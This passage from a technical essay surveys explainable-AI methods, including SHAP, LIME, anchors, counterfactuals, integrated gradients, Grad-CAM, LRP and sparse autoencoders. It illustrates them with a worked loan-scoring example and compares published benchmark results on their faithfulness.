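The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. The value function v(S) is the expected score when we know only the features in S. The fraction is the share of all orders in which the features in S come first and feature i comes next.

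In marginal SHAP, we calculate v(S) by keeping the applicant's values for the features in S and copying the others from random past applicants. If we reveal the loan size first, the expected score stays at 0, because the guarantor is still equally likely to be +1 or −1. Revealing the guarantor then adds 3 points. In the opposite order, the loan size adds the 3 points, so each of the two features contributes 1.5 on average. Home ownership adds 1 and savings add 4 in any order. The four contributions sum to 8.

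Lundberg and Lee showed that only this division has three properties. The contributions add up to the prediction, a missing feature gets a contribution of zero, and if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every combination of other features, its contribution does not fall. However, the proof starts from a given value function and does not cover how to choose it.

They also found that a regression much like LIME's can produce Shapley values. Their method, Kernel SHAP, switches features on and off and gives each combination S the weight

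(d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|) ]

where C(d, |S|) is the number of combinations of that size. The largest weights go to combinations with very few or nearly all of the features. LIME's usual weights are a heuristic choice, and in general they do not lead to Shapley values.

### Marginal and conditional averaging

Marginal SHAP ignores the link between home ownership and savings. It keeps the applicant's savings of 2 and pairs them with the home ownership of a random person. Conditional SHAP instead averages over people who resemble the applicant in the features we have revealed:

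v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

Learning that the applicant owns a home now also raises our estimate of their savings. The expected score rises from 0 to 3, with 1 point from ownership itself and 2 from the savings that homeowners typically have. If we learn about the savings first, ownership adds almost nothing, because nearly everyone with savings of 2 owns a home. The average over both orders is 1.52 points for ownership and 3.48 for savings.

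Another option is to compare the applicant with one fixed reference case, such as a tenant with an average loan, no guarantor and savings of −1. This reference scores −3, so there are 11 points to divide.

| How SHAP fills in the unknown features | Loan size | Guarantor | Home ownership | Savings | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Conditional | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.52 | 3.48 | 8 |
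| One reference case | 0 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 11 |

All three rows are correct Shapley values for the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026) write in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the value function is often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based explanation. Marginal and conditional values are guaranteed to agree only when the features are independent.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations, but suggested assuming that inputs are independent to simplify the calculation, which gives the marginal version. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of widely used software such as TreeSHAP default to marginal averaging. The argument for this version is causal, since it describes what the function would return if we set its inputs ourselves, regardless of which inputs tend to occur together. Aas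 and colleagues advocate the conditional version because they want explanations to account for dependencies between inputs.

The disagreement matters most when a model ignores a feature. Suppose the lender deletes only the x3 term from the formula. Marginal SHAP then gives home ownership 0 points, but conditional SHAP gives it 1, because ownership still helps predict savings. Someone checking whether the formula uses home ownership therefore needs marginal SHAP. Conditional SHAP suits someone who wants to know what ownership indicates about a person's likely score, but it requires estimating a conditional distribution for every combination of features.

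The choice also affects the people who read the explanations. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, reviewed cases with one of eight versions of SHAP or with no explanation. No version made their decisions more accurate, but conditional SHAP raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58% compared with no explanation.

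### Anchors

An anchor is an if–then rule that almost guarantees the model's prediction, whatever the other features are. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) designed the method in *Anchors* because users of LIME can't tell which other inputs an explanation applies to. In one of their examples, the word "not" counted as positive in "This movie is not bad", and a reader might wrongly expect it to count as positive in other reviews. The anchor for this sentence is the rule that if a review contains both "not" and "bad", the model labels it positive.

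A rule A has a precision and a coverage. If D is the distribution that the samples come from,

precision(A) = the probability that f(z) = f(x), for samples z from D that satisfy A

coverage(A) = the probability that a sample from D satisfies A

The method searches for the rule with the widest coverage among those whose precision is very likely above a threshold, usually 95%. It starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, keeping the ten best candidates in each round. To use fewer queries, it samples most heavily where it is still unclear which candidate is better.

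Suppose the lender approves every score above 0. The software sorts savings into bins and puts our applicant in the bin "2 or more", which contains 8% of applicants. The lender approves 97% of the real applicants in that bin, so "savings of 2 or more" should be an anchor. But the original method keeps only the features in the rule and copies the rest of the row from a random applicant. Half of its samples are therefore tenants, although 99% of real applicants in this bin own a home. This lowers the estimated precision to 94%, just below the threshold, so the method has to add "homeowner" to the rule, making it longer than necessary.

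Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on 26 students, who had to predict what a model would do on new cases and could answer "I don't know". On an income dataset, students who had seen one anchor were right in 100% of the predictions they made, compared with 68% for those who had seen one LIME explanation, but they answered only 43% of the questions, compared with 89% with LIME. After two explanations on the same data, students' predictions were slightly more accurate with LIME. On data about released prisoners, about 98% of predictions were right after one explanation of either kind. Students needed less time per prediction with anchors in every comparison.

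Anchors work poorly near a decision boundary, where almost any change flips the prediction. One anchor in the paper needed nine conditions and would apply to almost no one else. The Alan Turing Institute also lists the use of bins as a weakness, because they create arbitrary thresholds and discard detail.

### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have led to a different outcome. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant with an income of £30,000 who would have got the loan with £45,000. They argue that people who want to contest a decision, or get a better one next time, don't need to know how the model works. To find a counterfactual x′ with the desired output y′, they minimise

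λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where d is a distance, and they raise λ until the output is close enough to y′. They repeat the search from random starting points, because it can get stuck, and the different solutions can serve as alternative explanations.

Wachter and colleagues recommend counterfactuals for favourable decisions too, so we can look for the smallest change that would have led the lender to refuse our applicant. We measure distance as the sum of the changes to all four features. Two solutions tie for nearest, each with a distance of 8/3 and a score of exactly 0. In the first, only the loan size changes, falling from 1 to −1.67. In the second, the applicant has no guarantor and the loan size rises to 1.67. The first suggests that a smaller loan would have hurt the application, and the second that a larger one would have. Both are true, because the effect of loan size depends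 on the guarantor, but a lender that reports only one of them will mislead the applicant.

The choice of distance function can change the counterfactual even when there is no tie. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' grades, then looked for changes to each student's data that would make the network predict an average score. With ordinary distance, the counterfactual for one student lowered the earlier grade-point average from 3.9 to 1.2 and raised the entrance exam score slightly. When they divided each feature by its standard deviation, the counterfactual instead lowered the exam score from 36 to about 32 and barely changed the grade-point average. An unrestricted search also produced values such as −0.65 and 2.02 for race, which the dataset codes as 0 or 1.

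### What each method needs, and how many queries

Of these explainers, only the counterfactual search of Wachter and colleagues needs more than the model's outputs. It follows the model's gradients, so it can't explain a decision tree or a model that can only be queried through an interface. A search that only submits inputs and reads outputs can also find counterfactuals, since their definition doesn't require gradients, but it takes more computation.

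| Method | What it needs from the model | How the number of queries grows |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | A score or label for each sample | The user sets the number of samples |
| SHAP, exact | A score for each sample | Doubles with each added feature |
| SHAP, by sampling | A score for each sample | Roughly in proportion to the number of features |
| Anchors | A label for each sample | With the number of candidate rules, and steeply when candidates are nearly tied |
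| Counterfactuals, with gradients | Scores and gradients | With the number of search steps and restarts |
| Counterfactuals, without gradients | A score or label for each attempt | With the number of combinations of changes |

In its original timings, LIME used 5,000 samples. It took under 3 seconds on a laptop to explain a random forest of 1,000 trees, but about 10 minutes to explain one prediction of Inception, an image network.

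Exact SHAP needs at least 2^d operations for d features, as *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) points out. The lender's four features make 16 combinations, while 20 features make about a million. Each combination also needs an average over many past applicants, so using 100 applicants would multiply the queries by up to 100. Tree models have a fast exact method that uses their splits, but other models usually need sampling.

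*Adalina* (2026) shows that a modified Kernel SHAP can get within ε of the exact values, with probability at least 1 − δ, using a number of queries that grows as

(d / ε²) · log(1/δ)

if the model's outputs are bounded. Doubling the number of features doubles the queries, and halving the error quadruples them. That is a huge improvement on 2^d, but precise values remain expensive when each query is slow.

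A counterfactual search without gradients takes a lot of computation when several features must change at once. With 20 features and 10 alternative values for each, there are 200 single changes to try and 19,000 changes to pairs of features.

### What generalisability buys

The main benefit of explainers that work on any model is that developers can choose a model for its performance and explain it afterwards. If they replace a tree ensemble with a neural network, the explanations keep the same format, so developers can compare the two models feature by feature.

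Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. The classifier was 94% accurate on held-out data, but the explanation of one prediction listed words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The held-out data had the same flaw, so testing accuracy on it could not reveal the problem.

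The other benefit is that a customer or an auditor can apply LIME or SHAP to a commercial system through its public interface. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) counts this as a particular strength of such methods. Explainers that need a model's parameters usually can't be used on these systems, because companies that sell access to a model rarely share its parameters.

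### What it costs

The explainers often query the model on inputs that almost never occur. When marginal SHAP hides the applicant's home ownership and keeps savings at 2, half of its samples are tenants with savings of 2, though only about one tenant in 740 has savings that high. The lender's formula gives such a person a sensible score, but a model trained on past applicants would have had almost no similar examples, so its output could be very unreliable. LIME has the same problem because, as *Regional Explanations* (2026) notes, its usual sampling also ignores the dependence between features.

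Sampling also adds noise, so two runs of LIME on the same prediction can give different coefficients. Ribeiro and colleagues called their method "fairly robust to sampling noise" because distant samples get little weight, but *Regional Explanations* cites several later studies that found it unstable. The weighting can also make the result noisier, because a narrow kernel may leave only a few samples with much weight.

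Many of an explainer's settings have no meaning outside the method. A bank can justify a limit on loan size by its past losses, but it has no similar basis for choosing a kernel width of 1.5. Whoever runs the explainer must make similar choices about the number of samples, the reference case and the distance function, and the person who receives the explanation seldom learns what they were.

LIME and SHAP also give each feature a single number, which hides interactions. Marginal SHAP assigns 1.5 points to our applicant's guarantor, but removing the guarantor would lower the score by 6. Attributions of this type can provably be uninformative about what happens when an input changes, and in practice different explainers often rank the same features differently. Sarpong and Commey report that adversarial manipulation can produce almost any attribution map while barely changing the prediction,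 so a provider can build a model whose explanations look harmless.

### Replies and recent repairs

Marginal SHAP's use of unrealistic inputs is defensible when the goal is to explain the function itself. A function has a value for every input, and an auditor who wants to know whether the lender's model uses home ownership should be free to vary it alone. This defence is weaker when the explanation is meant to describe how the model treats real people, because much of the explanation may depend on inputs that no real person would have.

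Wachter and colleagues defend the assumption that features vary independently in counterfactual explanations. Counterfactuals can help people spot errors in their records, and a clerk can mistype an income without changing anything else. The argument does not extend to advice, because someone who takes a better-paid job to raise their income may also have to move house, and both changes will appear in the model's inputs.

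Ribeiro and colleagues anticipated worries about faithfulness, noting that LIME can measure and report how well its linear model fits the samples. This is useful and takes no extra work. But the measure uses the same neighbourhood as the explanation, so it can't show that the neighbourhood was sensible. For our applicant, the linear model fits perfectly when every sample keeps the guarantor, but the user still learns nothing about what happens without one.

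Several recent papers change LIME's sampling or its linear model. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* proposes HF-LIME, which samples from a ball around the case and fits a nonlinear model. On three types of classifier, HF-LIME's error was lower and varied less than LIME's. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) replaces the linear model with a neural decision tree, and *ABLE* (2025) builds its local model from pairs of adversarial points, which are slightly altered inputs that change the original model's prediction. These methods can follow a curved function more closely, but a more flexible local model is harder to read, and someone still has to choose the size of the neighbourhood.

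Progress on SHAP has mostly been in speed. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) fits a simple model to the sampled outputs, calculates that model's Shapley values exactly, and uses sampling only to correct the remaining error. With enough samples, a tree-based version can have an error several orders of magnitude smaller than that of the previous best method. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues trained a network to predict SHAP values directly, so each new explanation takes a single pass. Fraud-detection systems that must respond within milliseconds need this speed.

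Faster calculation still leaves open which Shapley values to calculate. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind an attribution. This seems to me the most practical of these fixes, because it takes almost no effort and would let readers see why two explanations differ.

### Large language models

A language model returns text, so an explainer first has to turn the text into a number. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* describes a common approach. Suppose a prompt asks for code to sort a list. The explainer deletes a word, runs the model again and measures how similar the new response is to the original. If deleting "sort" changes the response completely, "sort" gets a high score. The scores depend on the similarity measure. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) says its authors know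 of no well-founded theory of Shapley values for open-ended text.

Another problem is that the same prompt can produce different answers. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) prove in *llmSHAP* that SHAP contributions may then no longer add up to the right total. In the Shapley formula, the value of each intermediate combination appears with both a plus and a minus sign. If the explainer runs the model separately for each appearance, the two results may differ and fail to cancel.

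Storing the first answer for each combination and reusing it restores the correct total. It also cuts the calls needed for d features from d·2^d to 2^d, or from 10,240 to 1,024 for 10 features. Naudot and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting explanation makes the model look less random than it is. They tested the method on GPT-4.1 mini through OpenAI's interface, using lists of 4 to 10 symptoms as the features. A simpler version that considers only three neighbouring symptoms at a time needs 64 combinations for 10 symptoms, but does not guarantee that the contributions add up to the correct total.

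Real prompts are much longer than a list of ten symptoms. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) explains inputs with hundreds of words or sentences and also finds interactions between them. Their earlier method, SPEX, needed about 20,000 model runs for an input with 100 features. ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many for equally faithful explanations. It hides random parts of the input, trains an ensemble of decision trees to predict how the output changes, and extracts the important interactions from the trees. This works because interactions among many features usually come with interactions among fewer of them. For example, if three words matter jointly, pairs of them tend to matter too.

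Explanations from ProxySPEX predicted the effects of hiding parts of the input about 15% to 25% better than explanations that give each feature one number. But some of the experiments used the probability the model assigned to its original answer, which many commercial interfaces don't provide. ProxySPEX also still needs many queries to the model. The largest runs used 8·n·log2(n) queries for n features, so explaining one answer with 128 sentences as the features would take about 7,200 queries.

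*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that, once trained, can explain a model's responses without querying the model again. Prompts and responses are first collected from the model, and a separate network is trained to recognise which sentences belong together. A second network then learns to pick out the prompt sentences that best match a given sentence of the response. The method requires only the text that the model returns.

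However, the second network identifies which sentences usually go together, which may not be what caused the response. If two sentences in a prompt make the same point, both will match the answer even if the model would have given it with only one of them. Rezaee and colleagues describe their approach as observational, not causal. Finding the cause of a particular answer still requires changing the prompt and running the model again.

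## Explainers built for one kind of model

If the lender hands over the model itself, we can work directly with its splits, weights and activations instead of querying it with invented applications. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, make the usual argument that an explainer can produce better explanations by using the details of a particular kind of model. It is easy to show that this makes explainers faster but harder to show that it makes their explanations more faithful, and the evidence on faithfulness is mixed.

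### TreeSHAP

TreeSHAP takes a decision tree, or a model that adds up many trees, and returns exact Shapley values for one case. Lundberg and colleagues introduced it in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018). The method works because a tree has a limited number of leaves, and only the features on the path to a leaf determine whether a case reaches it.

Suppose the lender replaces the formula with a small tree that splits applicants by home ownership, then splits homeowners by savings. Homeowners with savings above 1 score 4.6, other homeowners 1.4 and tenants −3. Our applicant scores 4.6. To find the expected score when we know only some features, the algorithm works down the tree. If it knows the feature used at a split, it follows the applicant's branch. If not, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training cases that went each way.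 If we know only that savings are 2, the tenants' leaf and the 4.6 leaf each get half the weight, so the expected score is 0.8.

Repeating this walk for every combination of M features, in T trees with L leaves each, takes time that grows as T·L·M·2^M, according to *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019). TreeSHAP handles all the combinations in one pass by recording, at each branch, what proportion of the combinations of each size would go that way. It tracks each size separately because the Shapley formula weights a combination by its size. Its running time grows as T·L·D², where D is the depth of the trees, and a newer algorithm in *Linear TreeShap* (2022) reduces this to T·L·D. For 1,000 trees with 64 leaves each, depth 6 and 20 features, the three methods take about 1.3 trillion, 2.3 million and 384,000 steps, ignoring constant factors.

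Sarpong and Commey distinguish two versions of TreeSHAP. The path-dependent version uses the branch weights described above, and the interventional version uses marginal averaging over a reference dataset. For our applicant, the path-dependent version gives 3.4 points to home ownership and 1.2 to savings, and the interventional version gives 3.0 and 1.6. Sarpong and Commey describe the path-dependent version as a conditional expectation, but true conditional SHAP would give 1.6 to home ownership and 3.0 to savings. The path-dependent result differs because the tree splits on ownership first, and the algorithm sends half the weight to the tenants even when savings are known to be 2. It therefore ignores the link between the two features.

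### Gradients and integrated gradients

A neural network's output usually changes smoothly with its input, so we can calculate the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each feature. This takes one backward pass. For images, the absolute value of the slope at each pixel gives a saliency map, a picture of where small changes would change the output most.

At our applicant's values, the lender's original formula has slopes of 3, 3, 1 and 2. Multiplying each slope by its feature's value gives 3, 3, 1 and 4. These add up to 11, not 8, because the product of loan size and guarantor is counted twice. Slopes can also wrongly suggest that no feature matters. If the lender capped all scores at 5, every slope would be zero because our applicant would be well above the cap.

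Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan published in 2017, fixes both problems by adding up slopes along a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x:

IGi = (xi − x′i) · ∫ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xi dα, with α running from 0 to 1

The contributions always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. It follows from the chain rule, because the terms inside the integrals sum to the rate at which f changes along the line, and integrating that rate gives the total change. From a baseline of all zeros, our applicant's contributions are 1.5, 1.5, 1 and 4, which add up to 8. With the cap, they are about 0.74, 0.74, 0.70 and 2.81, which add up to 5.

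The uncapped contributions match those from marginal SHAP only because of this particular formula. If the first term were 3·x1²·x2, integrated gradients would give loan size 2 points and the guarantor 1, whereas SHAP with the same baseline would give each 1.5. Integrated gradients uses the model's slopes, but it still requires a choice of baseline and still evaluates the model on inputs that never occur. Along the path, x2 takes every value between 0 and 1, although an applicant either has a guarantor or doesn't.

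### Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation

A convolutional network slides small filters over an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid that records how strongly it responded in each part of the image. Grad-CAM uses these maps to show which areas raised the score for a class. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, start by averaging the gradient over each map to get a single weight:

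αk = (1/Z) · Σ ∂y/∂Ak(i, j)

Here y is the class score, Ak(i, j) is the activation of map k at position (i, j), and the sum runs over all Z positions. The heat map is then

ReLU(α1·A1 + α2·A2 + …)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose one map responds to pointed ears and has weight 0.5, while another responds to grass and has weight −0.2. Where their activations are 4 and 5, the heat is 0.5·4 − 0.2·5 = 1. Where there is only grass, it is zero.

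Averaging the gradient over each feature map suits networks such as ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network that averages each of its last feature maps over the image and then adds up the averages with fixed weights. The gradient is therefore the same at every position in a map, so averaging it loses no information. Before the ReLU, the heat values add up to the class score, apart from a constant. But the heat map is coarse, because the last feature maps are 7 by 7 grids and each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels of a standard input image.

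Guided Backpropagation gives much finer detail. It calculates the gradient as usual, except that it also sets negative gradient values to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass. This removes much of the noise, but the result is no longer the model's gradient.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, starts from the output score and passes it back through the network. Each unit divides the relevance it receives among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

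Ri = Σj [ ai·wij / Σk ak·wkj ] · Rj

Here ai is the activation of unit i, wij is the weight from unit i to unit j in the next layer, and R is relevance. The method needs all the weights and activations and returns a number for each pixel or word. Total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, except for what the network's constants absorb.

When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, the denominator is close to zero and the relevances would become huge. Most versions of LRP therefore modify the rule. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes one family that divides relevance separately among the positive and the negative contributions, multiplies the first set by α and the second by β, and subtracts the second from the first. Choosing α − β = 1 preserves the total relevance.

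For our applicant, the lender's formula adds 3, 1 and 4, so LRP gives 1 point to home ownership and 4 to savings. The other 3 points come from the product of loan size and guarantor, and LRP's rule for dividing sums can't split them between the two. Convolutional networks consist mostly of weighted sums, so this limitation rarely matters for them.

### Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs

Attributions to the input don't show what a language model does between receiving a prompt and producing an answer. Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs are meant to describe these intermediate steps.

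A sparse autoencoder needs a large collection of activations from one layer of the model. It converts each activation vector a into a much longer list of features h, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the original:

h = ReLU(We·a + be)

â = Wd·h + bd

Training adjusts the matrices W and the constants b to minimise ‖a − â‖² + λ·Σhi. The first term penalises errors in the copy, and the second penalises the use of many features. Suppose a layer has two units and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) is 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, with a penalty of 7λ, or 5 times the third, with a penalty of 5λ, so training favours the single feature.

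The autoencoder outputs a list of active features for each token. Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly, and the features they find depend partly on the dictionary size they choose. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that by mid-2024 researchers could extract features from models with billions of parameters. They also list as a problem that features are unstable between training runs. An autoencoder learns to copy activations, not to predict what the model does with them, so a feature may describe information that is present but has no effect on the answer.

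Attribution graphs connect features across layers. The method that Ameisen and colleagues published in 2025 replaces the model's feedforward layers, which process each token separately, with transcoders. Transcoders resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to predict a layer's output from its input. For a given prompt, the researchers then freeze the attention pattern (how much each token draws on every other token) and the factors that rescale the activations. They also add error terms for whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce.

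With these parts frozen, the input to each feature is a weighted sum of earlier features. The contribution of a source feature s to a target feature t is

contribution(s → t) = hs · wst

where wst combines the weights along all the direct routes from s to t. The contributions to a feature add up to its total input, much as relevance does in LRP. Removing the small ones leaves a graph that leads from the prompt to the answer. For a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it might lead from a feature for Dallas through one for Texas to "Austin".

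Such a graph covers a single prompt, and its error terms are unexplained parts of the computation. Because the attention pattern is frozen, the graph doesn't show why the model attended to one word and not another. Researchers test a graph by suppressing a feature in the original model and checking whether the answer changes as the graph predicts. Both methods normally need new training for each model, although some researchers have tried to reuse dictionaries.

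### When the model lacks the feature

Each of these explainers depends on something in the model's design.

| Explainer | What the model must have | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP | Splits and leaves | There is nothing for the algorithm to walk through |
| Integrated gradients | An output that changes smoothly | In a tree, the slopes are zero except at sudden jumps, so every feature gets zero |
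| Guided Backpropagation | ReLU units | It reduces to the plain gradient |
| Grad-CAM | Feature maps that lead directly to the class score | The heat map may be blank or badly placed |
| LRP | Layers that compute weighted sums | The relevances no longer add up to the score |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations that researchers can record | It has no training data |
| Attribution graph | Layers that transcoders can imitate | Error terms take up much of the graph |

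Guided Backpropagation fails without warning on networks that don't use ReLUs. Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues compared 11 explainers on three image networks in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (2026). On ResNet-50, Guided Backpropagation scored very differently from the plain gradient. On a vision transformer, which uses smoother units instead of ReLUs, the two methods scored identically on four of the six measures and almost identically on the other two. A user who ran Guided Backpropagation on such a transformer would still get a heat map, but the "guided" part would have done nothing.

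Grad-CAM needed changes to work on transformers. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each one as a token. The original design, ViT, computes the class score from an extra token, so the patch tokens in the final layer have no effect on the score. Their gradients are zero, so Grad-CAM would return a blank map. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, therefore use the standard fix of taking the tokens at the start of the last block of layers and arranging them back into a grid.

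They then measured how much of the heat fell on the labelled object in 1,000 images, where a random map would score 18%. Grad-CAM scored 58% on ResNet-50 and 56% on ViT-B/16, so the fix seems to work. It scored only 27% on EfficientViT-B2, a transformer that uses linear attention, which needs less compute than standard attention. This network has a 7 by 7 grid of features, but Nishankar and colleagues found that its features vary only about half as much across the image as those of Swin, another transformer. They conclude that linear attention spreads information over the whole grid, so each position no longer corresponds to a part of the image.

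This explanation is plausible, but they measured the variation on only 20 images. A map that misses the object may still be faithful if the network relies on the background. On one of the benchmark's measures of faithfulness, Grad-CAM did better on EfficientViT-B2 (0.114) than on ViT-B/16 (0.013).

A more elaborate version, Grad-CAM++, failed on ViT-B/16. Grad-CAM++ weights each position by a ratio of higher-order derivatives, and the denominator can pass through zero when every token attends to every other. Its average sensitivity to tiny changes in the image was 0.19 on ResNet-50 and 17.2 on ViT-B/16. A few images cause most of the increase. In a rerun on 100 images, the median sensitivity was 2.0 and the highest was 523.

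LRP had a deeper problem, because attention multiplies the information in each token by a proportion that the network also computes from the tokens. Transformers also rescale activations by a factor that depends on the input. *Playing the Network Backward* describes two ways of redesigning LRP. One of them, conservative propagation, holds the proportions and scaling factors fixed, which turns the layer back into a weighted sum. Like an attribution graph, it then can't explain why the model attended where it did.

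AttnLRP passes relevance through the attention calculation as well. At each product, it gives half the relevance to each factor, and it approximates the softmax (the function that turns attention scores into proportions) with a straight line. In our example, the halving rule would split the remaining 3 points into 1.5 for loan size and 1.5 for the guarantor, the same split that integrated gradients gives from zero. But AttnLRP's rules cover only standard attention. Nishankar and colleagues could apply AttnLRP to only one of their seven transformers, because nobody had written rules for the kinds of attention in the other six.

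### The model-randomisation test

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that an explanation is useful for debugging only if it depends on what the model has learned. They replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, either cumulatively from the output layer backwards or in a single layer at a time, and compared the saliency maps before and after. They also compared a normally trained network with one trained on randomly shuffled labels.

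Some maps barely changed, and *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) names Guided Backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM as methods that do not depend on the model's parameters. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the tested methods fully passed. For a handwritten zero, most methods produced similar maps whether the network had learned from real or random labels. Whether a method passed sometimes depended on how the researchers compared the maps, since some numerical measures detected differences that were hard to see by eye.

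These results were worrying for model-specific explainers because the output of some methods barely depended on the weights, despite full access to them. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later showed that the outcome depends on the images. It used constructed images with more than one object, only one of which determined the correct label. On these images, both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation passed because they highlighted the relevant object in trained networks and gave visibly different maps for random ones. With a single object on an empty background, even an uninformative map may highlight the object because there is nothing else to highlight.

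*Playing the Network Backward* reran the test with a method that reproduces a common form of LRP. After ViT-B/16 was fully randomised, the method's maps still had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the originals, the highest of all the methods. But the routes that relevance took through the network changed sharply as soon as the first layer was randomised, so the calculation was responding to the weights. Much of the difference disappeared when the method combined all the routes into one number per pixel. This doesn't help someone who sees only the map, and the paper acknowledges that the maps failed the test.

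The randomisation test takes little compute and is still useful for detecting maps that mostly trace the outlines in the image. Passing it is weak evidence of faithfulness, since a map can change with the weights and still misrepresent what the model uses.

### Comparisons on the same network

Devireddy (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Explainable AI Methods*, applied LIME, SHAP, Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation to ResNet-50, using one image of each of seven animals. LIME and SHAP tended to highlight whole bodies, and for the coyote and the cat they also included some background. Grad-CAM highlighted smaller areas such as faces and beaks, while Guided Backpropagation highlighted fur, feathers and edges.

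Devireddy describes the model-specific explanations as more precise, but the study can't show that they are more faithful, because Devireddy judged the images by eye and measured nothing. When LIME highlights the background, either the network is using the background or LIME is wrong, and we can't tell which by looking at the image.

The original Grad-CAM paper measured faithfulness by comparing Grad-CAM's maps with those from occlusion, a model-agnostic method that covers one patch of the image at a time and records how the score changes. Over 2,510 images, Grad-CAM's maps had a modest rank correlation of 0.254 with the occlusion maps, compared with 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation.

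Later studies scored both kinds of explainer in the same way. *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (2024) used ROAD, a test that removes pixels, fills the gaps from their surroundings and records the effect on the model. Nishankar and colleagues blanked out groups of pixels and checked how well the attributions tracked the change in output. Kowsar and colleagues measured how fast the model's confidence recovered when they inserted the highest-ranked pixels first, and how fast it fell when they deleted them. *Playing the Network Backward* used a similar deletion test, called pixel flipping.

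| Study | Network and test | Model-specific | Model-agnostic |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* | ResNet-50, ROAD (higher is better) | Grad-CAM 0.12 | LIME 0.15, SHAP 0.13 |
| Nishankar and colleagues | ResNet-50, blanking (higher is better) | Grad-CAM 0.229, gradient 0.138, integrated gradients 0.035 | RISE 0.170, occlusion 0.160, LIME 0.015 |
| Nishankar and colleagues | ViT-B/16, blanking (higher is better) | Grad-CAM 0.013, AttnLRP −0.025, gradient −0.050 | RISE 0.089, occlusion 0.079, LIME −0.051 |
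| Kowsar and colleagues | ResNet-50, insertion (higher is better) | Grad-CAM 0.630, integrated gradients 0.320 | Occlusion 0.248 |
| Kowsar and colleagues | ResNet-50, deletion (lower is better) | Grad-CAM 0.165, integrated gradients 0.055 | Occlusion 0.073 |
| *Playing the Network Backward* | ViT-B/16, pixel flipping (lower is better) | AttnLRP 6.43, gradient 8.08 | Kernel SHAP 7.50 |

RISE hides random parts of an image thousands of times and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that left the model's score high.

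Neither model-specific nor model-agnostic methods consistently perform better. The ROAD scores differ by at most 0.03, while the spread across images is about 0.2. In the blanking test, the differences between methods across all eight networks were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Kowsar and colleagues found that, on ResNet-50, Grad-CAM was the best of their 11 methods for insertion and the worst for deletion. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) tested versions of these maps that are provably stable under small changes to the image. On ResNet-18, deleting the pixels ranked highest by LRP, which is model-specific, and RISE, which is not, reduced the model's performance most. Deleting those ranked highest by Grad-CAM, which is also model-specific, reduced it least.

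The best evidence that internal access helps is AttnLRP's lead over Kernel SHAP on 565 test images. The gap is well outside the margin of error, and AttnLRP took 0.1 seconds per image, compared with 6.7 for Kernel SHAP. Some of the lead may come from AttnLRP's finer units, since Kernel SHAP had to assign one value to each of 80 image regions. AttnLRP also scored below RISE in Nishankar and colleagues' blanking test on the same type of network. That study removed the signs from all attributions before scoring them, so evidence against a class counted as evidence for it. This disadvantages methods that produce negative values, such as AttnLRP and LIME.

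Faithfulness tests may favour model-agnostic explainers. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) argues that methods like LIME and RISE are closer to faithful attribution than pure gradients because they measure what the model does when evidence is missing. This is an advantage if we want to know how hiding part of the image would affect the model. But the tests also hide parts of the image, so they favour methods that work the same way. A gradient can describe the effect of a tiny change exactly and still score badly.

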